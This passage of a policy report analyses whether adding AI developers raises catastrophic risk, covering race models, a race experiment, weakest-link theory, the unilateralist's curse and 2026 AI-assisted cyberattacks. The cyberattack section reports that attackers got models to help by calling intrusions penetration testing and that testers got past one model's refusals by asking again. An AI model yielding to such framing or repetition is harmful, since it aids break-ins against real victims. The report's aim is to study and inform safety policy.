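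The reasoning depends on each firm believing that somebody else will build AGI anyway, which is more plausible in a large field than in a field of two. If one firm's departure would stop the race or delay it for a long time, dropping out would be worth about zero in the example, which is better than −3.2. The belief helps explain why some leaders of AI companies warn about catastrophe and invest billions in AI while also asking for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm relieves the pressure on each of them. But this behaviour isn't strong evidence for the model, because a company might also ask for regulation that it expects to hurt its rivals more than itself.

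More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner in the model, but their effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below the critical size, firms can use the extra resources to improve safety as well as speed, so the risk can fall. Above it, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry but increase it in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both speed and safety.

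Two other policies can help in some circumstances. If one firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and everyone may be better off. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing when several developers have already weakened their promises to pause. A cautious government project can also lower the risk, according to UChicago Harris, partly by offering a safer route to AGI and partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. This project would add a competitor, so even in a model where fragmentation is dangerous, an entrant's effect depends on its goals.

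### When two competitors are the worst case

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, reaches nearly the opposite result. It finds that a race is most dangerous with two competitors and that adding more makes them less reckless. The main difference from the basic model is that every competitor's technology can cause the catastrophe, whether or not that competitor wins.

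In Polborn's model, N players each choose how loosely to restrict a technology. A looser technology is stronger in the competition that follows, but past some unknown point it kills everyone. Only the loosest choice determines whether this happens, so a player who is stricter than the loosest one gives up some chance of winning without making anybody safer. All the players therefore end up equally loose, which leaves only their shared level of looseness to be determined.

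Taking slightly more risk improves a player's chance of winning but also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would kill the player, no matter how many others die. The gain in the chance of winning shrinks as the number of players, N, grows, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the result against many rivals. When all the players are level, this gain is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The added danger to the player stays almost the same as N grows. In the basic model with no information, the gain stays the same as N grows and the added danger falls, because a team that loses does no harm.

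Polborn gives an example in which the prize is worth a tenth as much as the loss from a catastrophe, and small advantages are very likely to decide who wins. The formula puts the risk of catastrophe at about 42 per cent with two players, 32 per cent with five and 21 per cent with ten. It seems to overstate the improvement, because it rules out only gains from tiny changes. In the ten-player case, a player who loosened its restrictions by a tenth would raise its chance of winning from 10 to about 66 per cent while adding two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, which is worth doing for a prize of this size. More players still reduce the risk, but not by much. The lowest risks at which no player gains from any change, large or small, are about 42 per cent with two players, 38 per cent with five and 34 per cent with ten.

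There are two more reasons to be cautious about the falling figures. First, they describe the best outcome that the players could settle on, and ten players may find it harder to settle on than two. Complete recklessness is always another possible outcome in this model, because nobody gains by being careful alone when everyone else is reckless. Second, the risk falls only if the newcomer is no more reckless than the existing players, since the player who most wants to win sets the level of recklessness for everyone. In the two-player example, adding a third player who values the prize at half the loss from a catastrophe, instead of a tenth, raises the risk from 42 to about 74 per cent.

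Having more competitors can make each one more careful when any of them could destroy everything. This is not very reassuring for AI, because developers differ a lot in how careful they are, and each new one could be less careful than the rest.

### Responding to a rival's choices

In the basic model, each team chooses its safety level only once. Real developers choose again with every AI model they train, after seeing what their rivals have done. They can become more careful as the danger gets closer, or match a rival's carelessness. Among newer models, Fudenberg and Koh's allows for this by having two firms choose their speed at every moment, but Gan's keeps each developer's research share fixed over time.

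There is also some experimental evidence about how people respond to each other in a race. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other participant. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

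Unsafe choices also earned more points in each round, but they put the winner at risk of losing everything. This risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers had planned to compare the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and found no difference. After the first round, participants in both groups chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64 per cent. A separate gambling task that measured attitudes to risk didn't predict participants' choices either.

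The lack of a difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups is striking because two players in the 90 per cent group could expect about 7 points each if both always chose unsafe development, compared with 59 each if both always chose safe development.

A rival's behaviour was a much better predictor. In the fullest version of the analysis, a player who had just chosen safe development had about 84 per cent higher odds of switching to unsafe development if the opponent had just chosen unsafe development, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. If developers behave like this, one careless company could make its rivals less careful, and a field with more companies is more likely to contain a careless one.

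The evidence that falling behind makes people act less safely is weaker than the study's title implies. When both players had just chosen safe development, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers ran these analyses only after their planned comparisons had found nothing, and they warn against treating the associations as causal.

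Every race in the experiment had two players, so it doesn't show whether more competitors would have changed their behaviour. Players chose the unsafe option more than half the time, even though a setback harmed only the player who took the risk. A shared catastrophe would give them even less reason to hold back, because others would suffer part of the harm. However, players earned an extra 1.4 points in any round where they chose unsafe development, so some of what looks like race pressure may have been a response to the extra points.

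### How close the competitors are

The basic model draws a newcomer's capability at random from the same range as every other team's, but a new AI company usually starts well behind the leaders. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the risk depends only on the gap between the top two. A newcomer that is clearly in third place or lower therefore doesn't affect the risk, but one that becomes a close second can raise it a lot. For example, if e is 1 and the leader was 0.5 ahead, a newcomer only 0.1 behind the leader raises the risk from 50 to 90 per cent.

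The basic model also assumes that all teams have the same enmity towards each other. If their enmity differs, the same algebra implies that the leader's safety depends on the runner-up's enmity and not on its own, because the leader is trying to stop the runner-up from overtaking. With a lead of 0.2, even a leader that cares a great deal about safety has to run an 80 per cent risk if the runner-up's enmity is 1. If the runner-up's enmity is 0.25, so that it would be nearly as happy to see the leader win safely as to win itself, the risk falls to 20 per cent.

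Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, describes competitive pressure as the slope of a curve that plots a developer's chance of winning against its effort, with its rivals' effort held constant. The slope is flat if luck decides the race, or if the developer is so far ahead or behind that extra effort won't change the result. It can be very steep when developers are nearly tied, and this is when safety work most reduces a developer's chance of winning. As pressure rises, some competitors drop out, and the rest put more effort into winning and less into everything else.

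This helps to explain why the models give different answers about the number of competitors. An extra competitor can make the slope steeper by closing a gap, or flatter by making any one developer's effort less likely to decide the result. Polborn's figures depend heavily on the slope. If it is flatter in the two-player example, so that small advantages count for much less (an exponent of 3 in the contest formula instead of 30), the risk falls from 42 to about 7 per cent. Going from two players to ten, by the same formula, only halves the risk.

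In the basic model, the team with the highest score wins for certain, however small its lead. Relaxing this assumption changes the result about information. Emery-Xu's *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* finds that letting rivals see each other's capabilities makes a race less risky than keeping them private, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Rivals that discover they are far apart can compete less, while those that discover they are close may cut safety drastically. The race also becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more compared with the winner's. This makes sense if losers tend to have cut corners to catch up.

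Competitive pressure threatens only some kinds of safety. Business customers don't want an AI agent that deletes their files, so preventing this improves the product, and tougher competition may encourage it. Pressure is most likely to reduce safety work that doesn't help a developer win, such as testing for rare but catastrophic failures or holding back a finished model for another month. People who disagree about whether competition makes AI safer are often talking about different kinds of safety.

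At the end of 2026, extra safety work probably reduced the chance of winning most for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Leads at the frontier were short, so any of the three could lose its place by spending a few more weeks on testing. A developer a year behind had little chance of taking first place, whatever it did about safety. It might still cut corners on safety to win a different race, for example to have the best open-weight model or the best model in its own country. If so, the industry contains several overlapping races, and the total number of developers is a poor guide to the pressure in any of them.

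For someone considering starting an AI company, the number of existing competitors matters less than whether the new company would get close enough to the leaders to worry them. A company that stays a year behind probably adds little pressure on the leaders. But most founders who want to influence how powerful AI turns out hope to reach the frontier, and a company that got there would add pressure where the race is already closest.

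## Does the outcome depend on the leader or on the least careful developer?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner of an AI race can cause a disaster, while Polborn assumes that any competitor can. Which assumption fits better depends on the danger. If the first very powerful AI determines what happens afterwards, the leader's care matters most. But a criminal who wants to misuse an AI model will look for the developer with the weakest safeguards, so the leader's care may make little difference.

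### Best effort, total effort and weakest link

Economists have studied a similar problem with public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. They traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of people's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot (or best-effort) rule, it equals the largest, as when many people try for a single prize that would benefit the whole community and only one has to succeed.

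Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer systems and illustrates them with a city's defences. If a wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, total effort matters. If the wall varies in height and attackers can climb over the lowest point, the weakest link matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

Under the weakest-link rule, a person who does less than the others lowers the result for everyone, including themselves, and nobody else can make up the difference. Under the best-shot rule, a person who expects somebody else to do better has no reason to contribute. Hirshleifer therefore expected the weakest-link rule to reduce free riding (benefiting from others' contributions without making one) and the best-shot rule to make it worse. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison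 and Hirshleifer, 1989) found this pattern in experiments.

For weakest-link dangers, this works well only when the participants want similar things. In Varian's model, each participant weighs the value of a reliable system against the cost of effort. Under the weakest-link rule, reliability depends on the participant with the lowest ratio of value to cost, and the others gain nothing by doing more than that participant. If all the participants are identical, adding more of them changes nothing. If they differ, reliability tends to fall as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who cares very little. Under the total-effort rule, reliability tends to rise, because the most motivated participant does the work.

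As the number of developers grows, the least careful one tends to be less careful and the most careful one more careful. As a rough illustration, suppose each developer's level of care is a random number between 0 and 100. The least careful developer scores 33 on average when there are two developers, 17 when there are five and 9 when there are ten. The most careful scores 67, 83 and 91 on average.

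### Which rule fits which danger

If one developer's AI could stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, the outcome would depend on that developer alone. This resembles the best-shot rule, under which the outcome depends on whoever contributes most to the public good, in this case safety. But the winner of a race is the developer with the most capable AI, who could be the least careful of all.

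Misuse of widely available models is closer to a weakest-link problem, because attackers can choose which model to use. Suppose ten developers offer equally capable models, and nine of them block 99 per cent of requests for help with an attack while the tenth blocks only 10 per cent. The average developer blocks about 90 per cent, but an attacker who uses the tenth developer's model gets help nine times out of ten. Better safeguards at the other nine wouldn't change this. The risk therefore depends on the least careful developer among those whose models are good enough for the attack.

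A developer could also lose control of its own AI during training or testing, whatever its rivals do. Every developer therefore adds risk. The least careful one adds the most, but the others add some too, as the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google showed. Loss of control is thus a milder version of the weakest-link problem. Cornes (2007) calls such intermediate cases "weaker-link" in *Weak Links, Good Shots*.

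Defence is often closer to the best-shot case, where the outcome depends on the leader. A model that finds a flaw in widely used software can help fix it for every user, so one very good model may be enough. A second developer with an equally good model adds little unless its model finds flaws the first one missed.

### Adding up independent risks

When any developer could cause a catastrophe by itself, the total risk depends on the chance that all of them avoid one. If developer i has a chance rᵢ of causing a catastrophe and the developers' chances are independent, the total risk is

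$$1 - (1 - r_1)(1 - r_2)\cdots(1 - r_n)$$

If three developers each carry a 5 per cent risk, the total risk is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. With ten developers, it is about 40 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how an industry can be very dangerous even when each developer seems fairly safe.

If a more careful developer, with a risk of only 1 per cent, joins the ten, the total rises to 40.7 per cent, because even a careful developer adds some risk. If it instead replaces one of the ten, the total falls to 37.6 per cent. The newcomer's effect therefore depends on whether it displaces a less careful developer. It could also help by making its rivals slightly safer. If its example lowered each of the other ten developers' risk from 5 to 4.9 per cent, that would be just enough to offset the risk it added.

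Real developers' risks aren't independent. They use similar training methods, hire from one another and sometimes train on the answers of one another's models, so the same hidden flaw could affect several of them. In the extreme case, a single flaw has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe at every developer and otherwise causes none, so the total risk is 5 per cent whether there are three developers or ten. In the table's middle case, about half of each developer's risk comes from a shared flaw. In every case, the careful newcomer's own 1 per cent risk is independent of the others.

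| Developers | Independent risks | About half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 5% | 14.3% | 9.8% | 5% |
| Ten at 5% | 40.1% | 24.8% | 5% |
| Ten at 5% and one at 1% | 40.7% | 25.6% | 6% |
| Nine at 5% and one at 1% | 37.6% | 23.6% | 6% |

The last column weakens the case for displacement. If the existing developers all have the same flaw, replacing one of them leaves the flaw in the other nine, and the newcomer adds its own risk. Finding the flaw and telling everyone about it would do far more good. When developers have more in common, their number matters less and sharing safety research becomes more valuable.

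*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that having more developers raises the odds of a catastrophic error, and that one developer's carelessness could devastate the entire industry, partly because the public would lose trust in all of them. This gives careful developers a commercial reason to police careless ones. Varian's analysis suggests that the law could help with weakest-link dangers by setting a standard of care and making only those who fall below it pay. This is better than making someone pay for all the harm regardless of fault, which doesn't generally work because people who expect compensation have less reason to be careful themselves.

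### When the most optimistic developer decides

Even a careful, well-meaning developer can do something harmful that its rivals have decided against. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take some action that affects everybody, and each acts if they judge that it would do more good than harm. Their judgements contain random errors. Most of the group may realise that a harmful action is harmful, but it will still happen if one member is too optimistic and goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

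If each member has a chance p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N members goes ahead is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

For example, suppose the true value of the action is −1 and people's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead rises to about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten, even if each is as careful and well-meaning as the person deciding alone.

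One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced them.

Releasing an open-weight model is a similar decision, since nobody can undo it. If ten developers have models with the same dangerous capability and nine keep theirs private, the tenth can still make it available to everyone. That developer will tend to be the one that most underestimates the danger or overestimates the benefits. The figure of 82 per cent is probably too high for ten real developers, because they see much of the same evidence and so make some of the same mistakes. But a developer that profits from a release is likely to judge it too favourably. The same selection may affect who starts AI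 companies, since the people most confident that they can build AI safely are the most likely to try.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone, for example by following the law, holding a vote or demanding stronger evidence. In one version of their model, two people who can't communicate should each act only if they estimate the value of acting at 0.54 or more, rather than whenever their estimate is above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1, which is as large as the typical error in their estimates.

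The main objection is that many valuable things have happened because somebody ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay, takes the objection further. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

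The objection has some force for open-weight models, because they let users keep their data private and let outside researchers study how a model works. Under the curse, the most optimistic developer decides whether to release, but this is a problem only if the release would do more harm than good. The stronger the models become, the more harm such a mistake could do.

### What attackers used in 2026

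Artex is a free program that connects AI models to hacking tools and lets them carry out most of a break-in by themselves. Evidence about Artex is particularly useful because the program works with almost any model, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's best. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI gave three reasons: the models' balance of capabilities, their relatively low cost and the lack of visible safeguards when attackers described the job as penetration testing (testing a system's security).

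DeepSeek's best model trailed the frontier by about eight months in the spring, so these attackers preferred a cheap, cooperative model to the strongest one. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, although V4 Pro didn't get as far. V4 Pro occasionally refused shorter hacking tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again.

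The security research group Unit 42 found a similar preference in an attacker known as knaithe, who had DeepSeek find targets and start attacks without human help. Knaithe also set up four other Chinese models and made limited use of Western ones. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, attributes this to Western models refusing to carry out offensive tasks.

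The use of such tools spread quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and largely attributed their speed, scale and low cost to hacking programs combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described Artex as an example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks.

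Artex shows how hard it is to undo a release. Its developer published it in August and removed it in October, after saying that criminals had abused it. By then other people had made copies and adapted versions, which attackers could still get in November.

This suggests that ordinary cybercrime follows the weakest-link pattern, but attackers can also get access to the leading developers' models. The resellers that the NCSC mentions sell illicit access to other companies' models, and Amazon found groups stealing login details for AI services on a large scale. Lawfare describes a hacker who used Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of the traces that attackers left behind, found that most of them could persuade models to help without sophisticated tricks. It also found that attackers' existing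 skill made a large difference to what they could do with AI. Several developers therefore had weak safeguards, and if only the developer with the weakest had improved them, many attackers would probably have moved to the next weakest.

These attacks were also far from catastrophic. The FBI's November alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions the theft of personal information from about 67,000 people in South Korea. According to the NCSC, the AI agents' tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker would have lacked. A much more ambitious attack might need a model as good as the leaders' best, in which case the cheap models would be no use until they caught up.

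### Whether the leaders can protect everyone else

Because followers catch up partly by copying the leaders, the leaders have more influence than the weakest-link rule suggests. They could delay the danger from everyone behind them by slowing down, and they can also limit what others copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's model is so far behind on cyberattacks. If that is right, a leader that restricts access to its strongest hacking capabilities may also keep followers from copying them.

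A leader can also use its head start to help defenders. UK AISI treats the delay before open-weight models catch up, recently four to seven months on cyber tasks, as time to prepare. Trusted organisations can use a new model to find and fix flaws before attackers have a model as capable. There is some evidence that this works. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. He said the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

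But once someone finds a flaw, every organisation that uses the software still has to install the fix, so defence becomes a weakest-link problem again. The FBI warned that Artex is good at finding neglected systems, such as websites for suppliers and old services that nobody watches closely. In one case, attackers who had broken into a backup service tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. The NCSC noted that none of the weaknesses it had seen attackers exploit were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Defenders had had much longer than seven months to fix many of these weaknesses.

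David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Defenders may be even less able to prepare for other kinds of misuse. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, defenders couldn't send out a software update, and developing and distributing a vaccine could easily take longer than the leaders' head start.

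A careful developer can give defenders a useful head start only if it reaches a dangerous capability before less careful developers do, and if defenders act on what it finds before the others catch up. Being close to the frontier isn't enough. A new developer six months behind the leaders would usually arrive too late to give defenders anything the leaders couldn't already give them.

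## Does one more careful developer reduce the danger or add to it?

A careful developer can make the world more dangerous even if its own models never hurt anyone, because its arrival may make other developers hurry and may bring powerful AI sooner by adding people, money and ideas to the field. Its own models also add some risk. The main benefit is displacement, meaning that it may take the lead, staff or customers from a less careful developer. It may also influence its rivals' standards, but that is a separate argument for entering, and it helps to know first whether entry makes sense without it.

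### The costs and benefits of entering

Weighing the benefit of a more careful winner, p(r − c), only against the harm from added race pressure, (1 − p)d, leaves out two costs. Let a be the risk that the entrant adds by bringing powerful AI forward, and m the risk from its own models when it doesn't win. Entry lowers the overall risk when

$$p\,(r - c) > (1 - p)\,d + a + m$$

With ten equal developers, the entrant's chance of winning (p) is one in ten. If the risk is 10 per cent without the entrant (r) and 5 per cent when it wins (c), the benefit on the left side is half a percentage point. An entrant that added 0.2 points of risk by speeding up the field and 0.3 points through possible accidents with its own models would cancel that benefit, even before counting any reaction from its rivals.

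Founders can easily overestimate how much a new company takes from its rivals. If the company hires a researcher from OpenAI, OpenAI will probably hire a replacement and lose only the difference in what the two people contribute, plus perhaps a few months of work. A safety mission can reduce the effect on rivals further, because it attracts people who would otherwise have stayed out of AI companies altogether. Hiring them adds staff to the field without taking any from rivals, and the same applies to money from investors who would not have funded another developer.

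A new developer can add to race pressure even if its own models aren't dangerous. In Gan's model, each developer races harder when there are more of them, even if their number doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given share of research. Any risk from the newcomer's own models would be in addition to that.

### New companies and splits

Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of OpenAI employees left to start their own company. A split like this seems to add less to the field than a company with new staff, since at first the same people are working on the same ideas in two places. But the two groups now compete, where they used to share their results. A LessWrong post on whether such splits speed up AI development describes the worry that both halves will hurry and neglect safety work more than capabilities work.

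The same post lists reasons why a split might do less harm. Two small teams may get less done than one large team, and rivals tend to publish less, which slows down everyone who reads their papers. Competition may also speed up straightforward engineering while making unexpected discoveries less likely, so a split would probably speed up powerful AI if it needs only larger versions of existing models, but could delay it if it needs a breakthrough.

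These reasons apply mainly to the early months. A successful new company soon raises its own money and hires from elsewhere, and so does the company its founders left. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. That result fits a split best at its founding, because the field later becomes larger as well as more divided.

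A split also changes the company left behind. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers care a lot about safety, and 20 of them leave along with ten colleagues who don't. Safety-minded people now make up two thirds of the new company but only a seventh of the old one. Whether the split lowers the risk depends on which company wins.

### An illustration with invented figures

In the basic race model, displacement and race pressure work against each other. Armstrong and colleagues found that when nobody knows anyone's capability and µ and e are both 1, n equal teams face a risk of disaster of 1 − 1/n. This report's own illustration adds an entrant whose AI would carry a risk of only 10 per cent, and which wins half as often as an equal rival would because its precautions slow it down. It assumes that the existing teams cut their own safety, as they would in response to any new rival.

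If there are n existing teams, an equal newcomer would win with probability 1/(n + 1), so the careful one wins with probability 1/(2(n + 1)). The risk from each of the others rises to n/(n + 1). The overall risk is

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)} \times 0.1 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{2(n+1)}\right) \times \frac{n}{n+1}$$

| Existing teams | Risk before entry | Added by race pressure | Removed by displacement | Risk after entry |
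|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 16.7 points | 9.4 points | 57% |
| Three | 67% | 8.3 points | 8.1 points | 67% |
| Five | 80% | 3.3 points | 6.1 points | 77% |
| Ten | 90% | 0.9 points | 3.7 points | 87% |

With two existing teams, even an entrant that carried no risk would raise the overall risk to 56 per cent. With five or ten existing teams, the careful entrant lowers the overall risk by nearly three percentage points.

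A careful entrant adds to the danger when there are few teams and reduces it when there are many, because the race pressure it adds shrinks faster than the benefit of displacing a more reckless winner. The pressure term, 1/(n(n + 1)), shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the number of teams, while the entrant's chance of winning shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number itself. Each win also prevents more harm in a crowded race, because the team that would otherwise have won is more reckless. The turning point here lies between three and four existing teams. With three, as many as there were at the frontier in late 2026, entry makes almost no difference.

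### Assumptions that reverse the result

The formula doesn't account for timing, so it leaves out the harm from AI arriving sooner. With five or ten teams, the benefit of a careful entrant is about 2.8 points. If the entrant makes powerful AI arrive sooner, and the lost preparation time adds three points to every team's risk, the added risk cancels the benefit.

The illustration also assumes that the race ends when somebody wins. Suppose the careful entrant beats five rivals, but one of them builds its own AI a few months later with the 83 per cent risk that the formula gives. The chance that at least one of the two AIs causes a disaster is then 85 per cent, so the careful entrant's win has not reduced the danger. This is the weakest-link problem again, and the entrant avoids it only if its AI can protect everyone from later ones.

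The entrant's chance of winning is probably the shakiest assumption. To break even, the entrant must win about 29 per cent of the time against two existing teams, 4.5 per cent against five and 1.1 per cent against ten. In the model, precautions directly lower a team's score, so a team with 90 per cent safety and no advantage in skill would beat two rivals with 33 per cent safety only about 3 per cent of the time. Against five rivals, it would win less than once in 10,000 races. It would then rarely take the win from a rival, but would add race pressure if its rivals still took it seriously. To win half as often as an equal rival, a careful company needs better researchers, more computing power, or a race in which caution lowers a team's score much less than the model assumes.

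Finally, the entrant has to stay careful. With five existing teams, entry helps as long as the newcomer's risk stays below 43 per cent. That leaves plenty of room, but it is little comfort because the starting figures are so high. Fernández Domingos and Han interpret their race experiment as evidence that people take risks because playing safe puts them at a disadvantage when a rival is gaining speed, not necessarily because they like risk. If so, founders' good intentions are a poor guide to what their company will do in a close race.

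### What happened when safety-minded founders entered

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg called AI the greatest risk of the century in an interview the following year, and when Google bought the company in 2014, the founders got it to promise an ethics board. DeepMind's success encouraged others to compete. Its program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, a year later. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee compared AlphaGo's effect on China to the Sputnik satellite's effect on the United States.

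DeepMind also helped bring about OpenAI. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email came out in Musk's later lawsuit. That December, they and their co-founders announced OpenAI as a non-profit with no need to make a financial return.

OpenAI most clearly affected a rival's speed when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but had not opened it to the general public. Within weeks, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and merged its two main AI research groups in April. This looks very much like the two-developer case, in which a leader has time to wait but loses that time when a challenger arrives.

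Anthropic's founders wanted a company that took safety more seriously than OpenAI did. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. So Anthropic did not start the chatbot race, although its existence may have given OpenAI a reason to hurry. Anthropic later became one of the leading developers.

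Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure couldn't affect the work. A company that releases no models puts little visible pressure on its rivals, but it still attracts money and talent. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025. That summer, Meta, a larger competitor, hired Gross.

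*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that Elon Musk also presented his company, xAI, as a correction to OpenAI and Google, whose AI he considered misaligned. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's experts gave xAI an F for safety, so a founder's stated motive is not enough to show that a company will be careful.

These companies didn't enter independently. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they worried about Google, and people who had left OpenAI started three more companies. An entrant's marginal effect should therefore include the effects of any companies that enter because of it. In the illustration with five existing teams, the careful newcomer lowers the risk from 80 to 77 per cent, but if it prompts one ordinary company to enter as well, the risk returns to 80 per cent.

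Anthropic's case is hard to judge, even under the illustration's simple rules. It entered when OpenAI and DeepMind were the clear leaders, so the two-team row is the closest match. In that row, an entrant that wins half as often as an equal rival adds to the danger. But Anthropic turned out to be an equal. An entrant with a one-in-three chance of winning and a 10 per cent risk would have lowered the overall risk slightly, from 50 to 48 per cent. If its risk had been 50 per cent, the overall risk would have risen to 61 per cent. The case for Anthropic therefore depends on it being much safer than OpenAI and Google, and the Future of Life Institute's grades, a C+ against two Cs, suggest a fairly small difference.

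This history doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Google might have released a chatbot a year later anyway, or a less careful company might have attracted the people who founded Anthropic. But the record does show that well-meaning entrants can speed up their rivals, and that this effect was most visible when there were few developers.

### How fast one careful developer is moving

The best evidence about the pace of development inside one of these companies is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, studied how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the research that produces their successors. A small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. The team concluded that Anthropic was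 improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, which could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Outsiders would have found the acceleration harder to detect, because some of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating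 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of it. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so without it Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

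Anthropic's safety policy treats AI-driven progress at twice the earlier pace as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had told investors that it might cross the threshold imminently, and on 10 November it said in an amended filing that it had done so, because of what it expected from future models.

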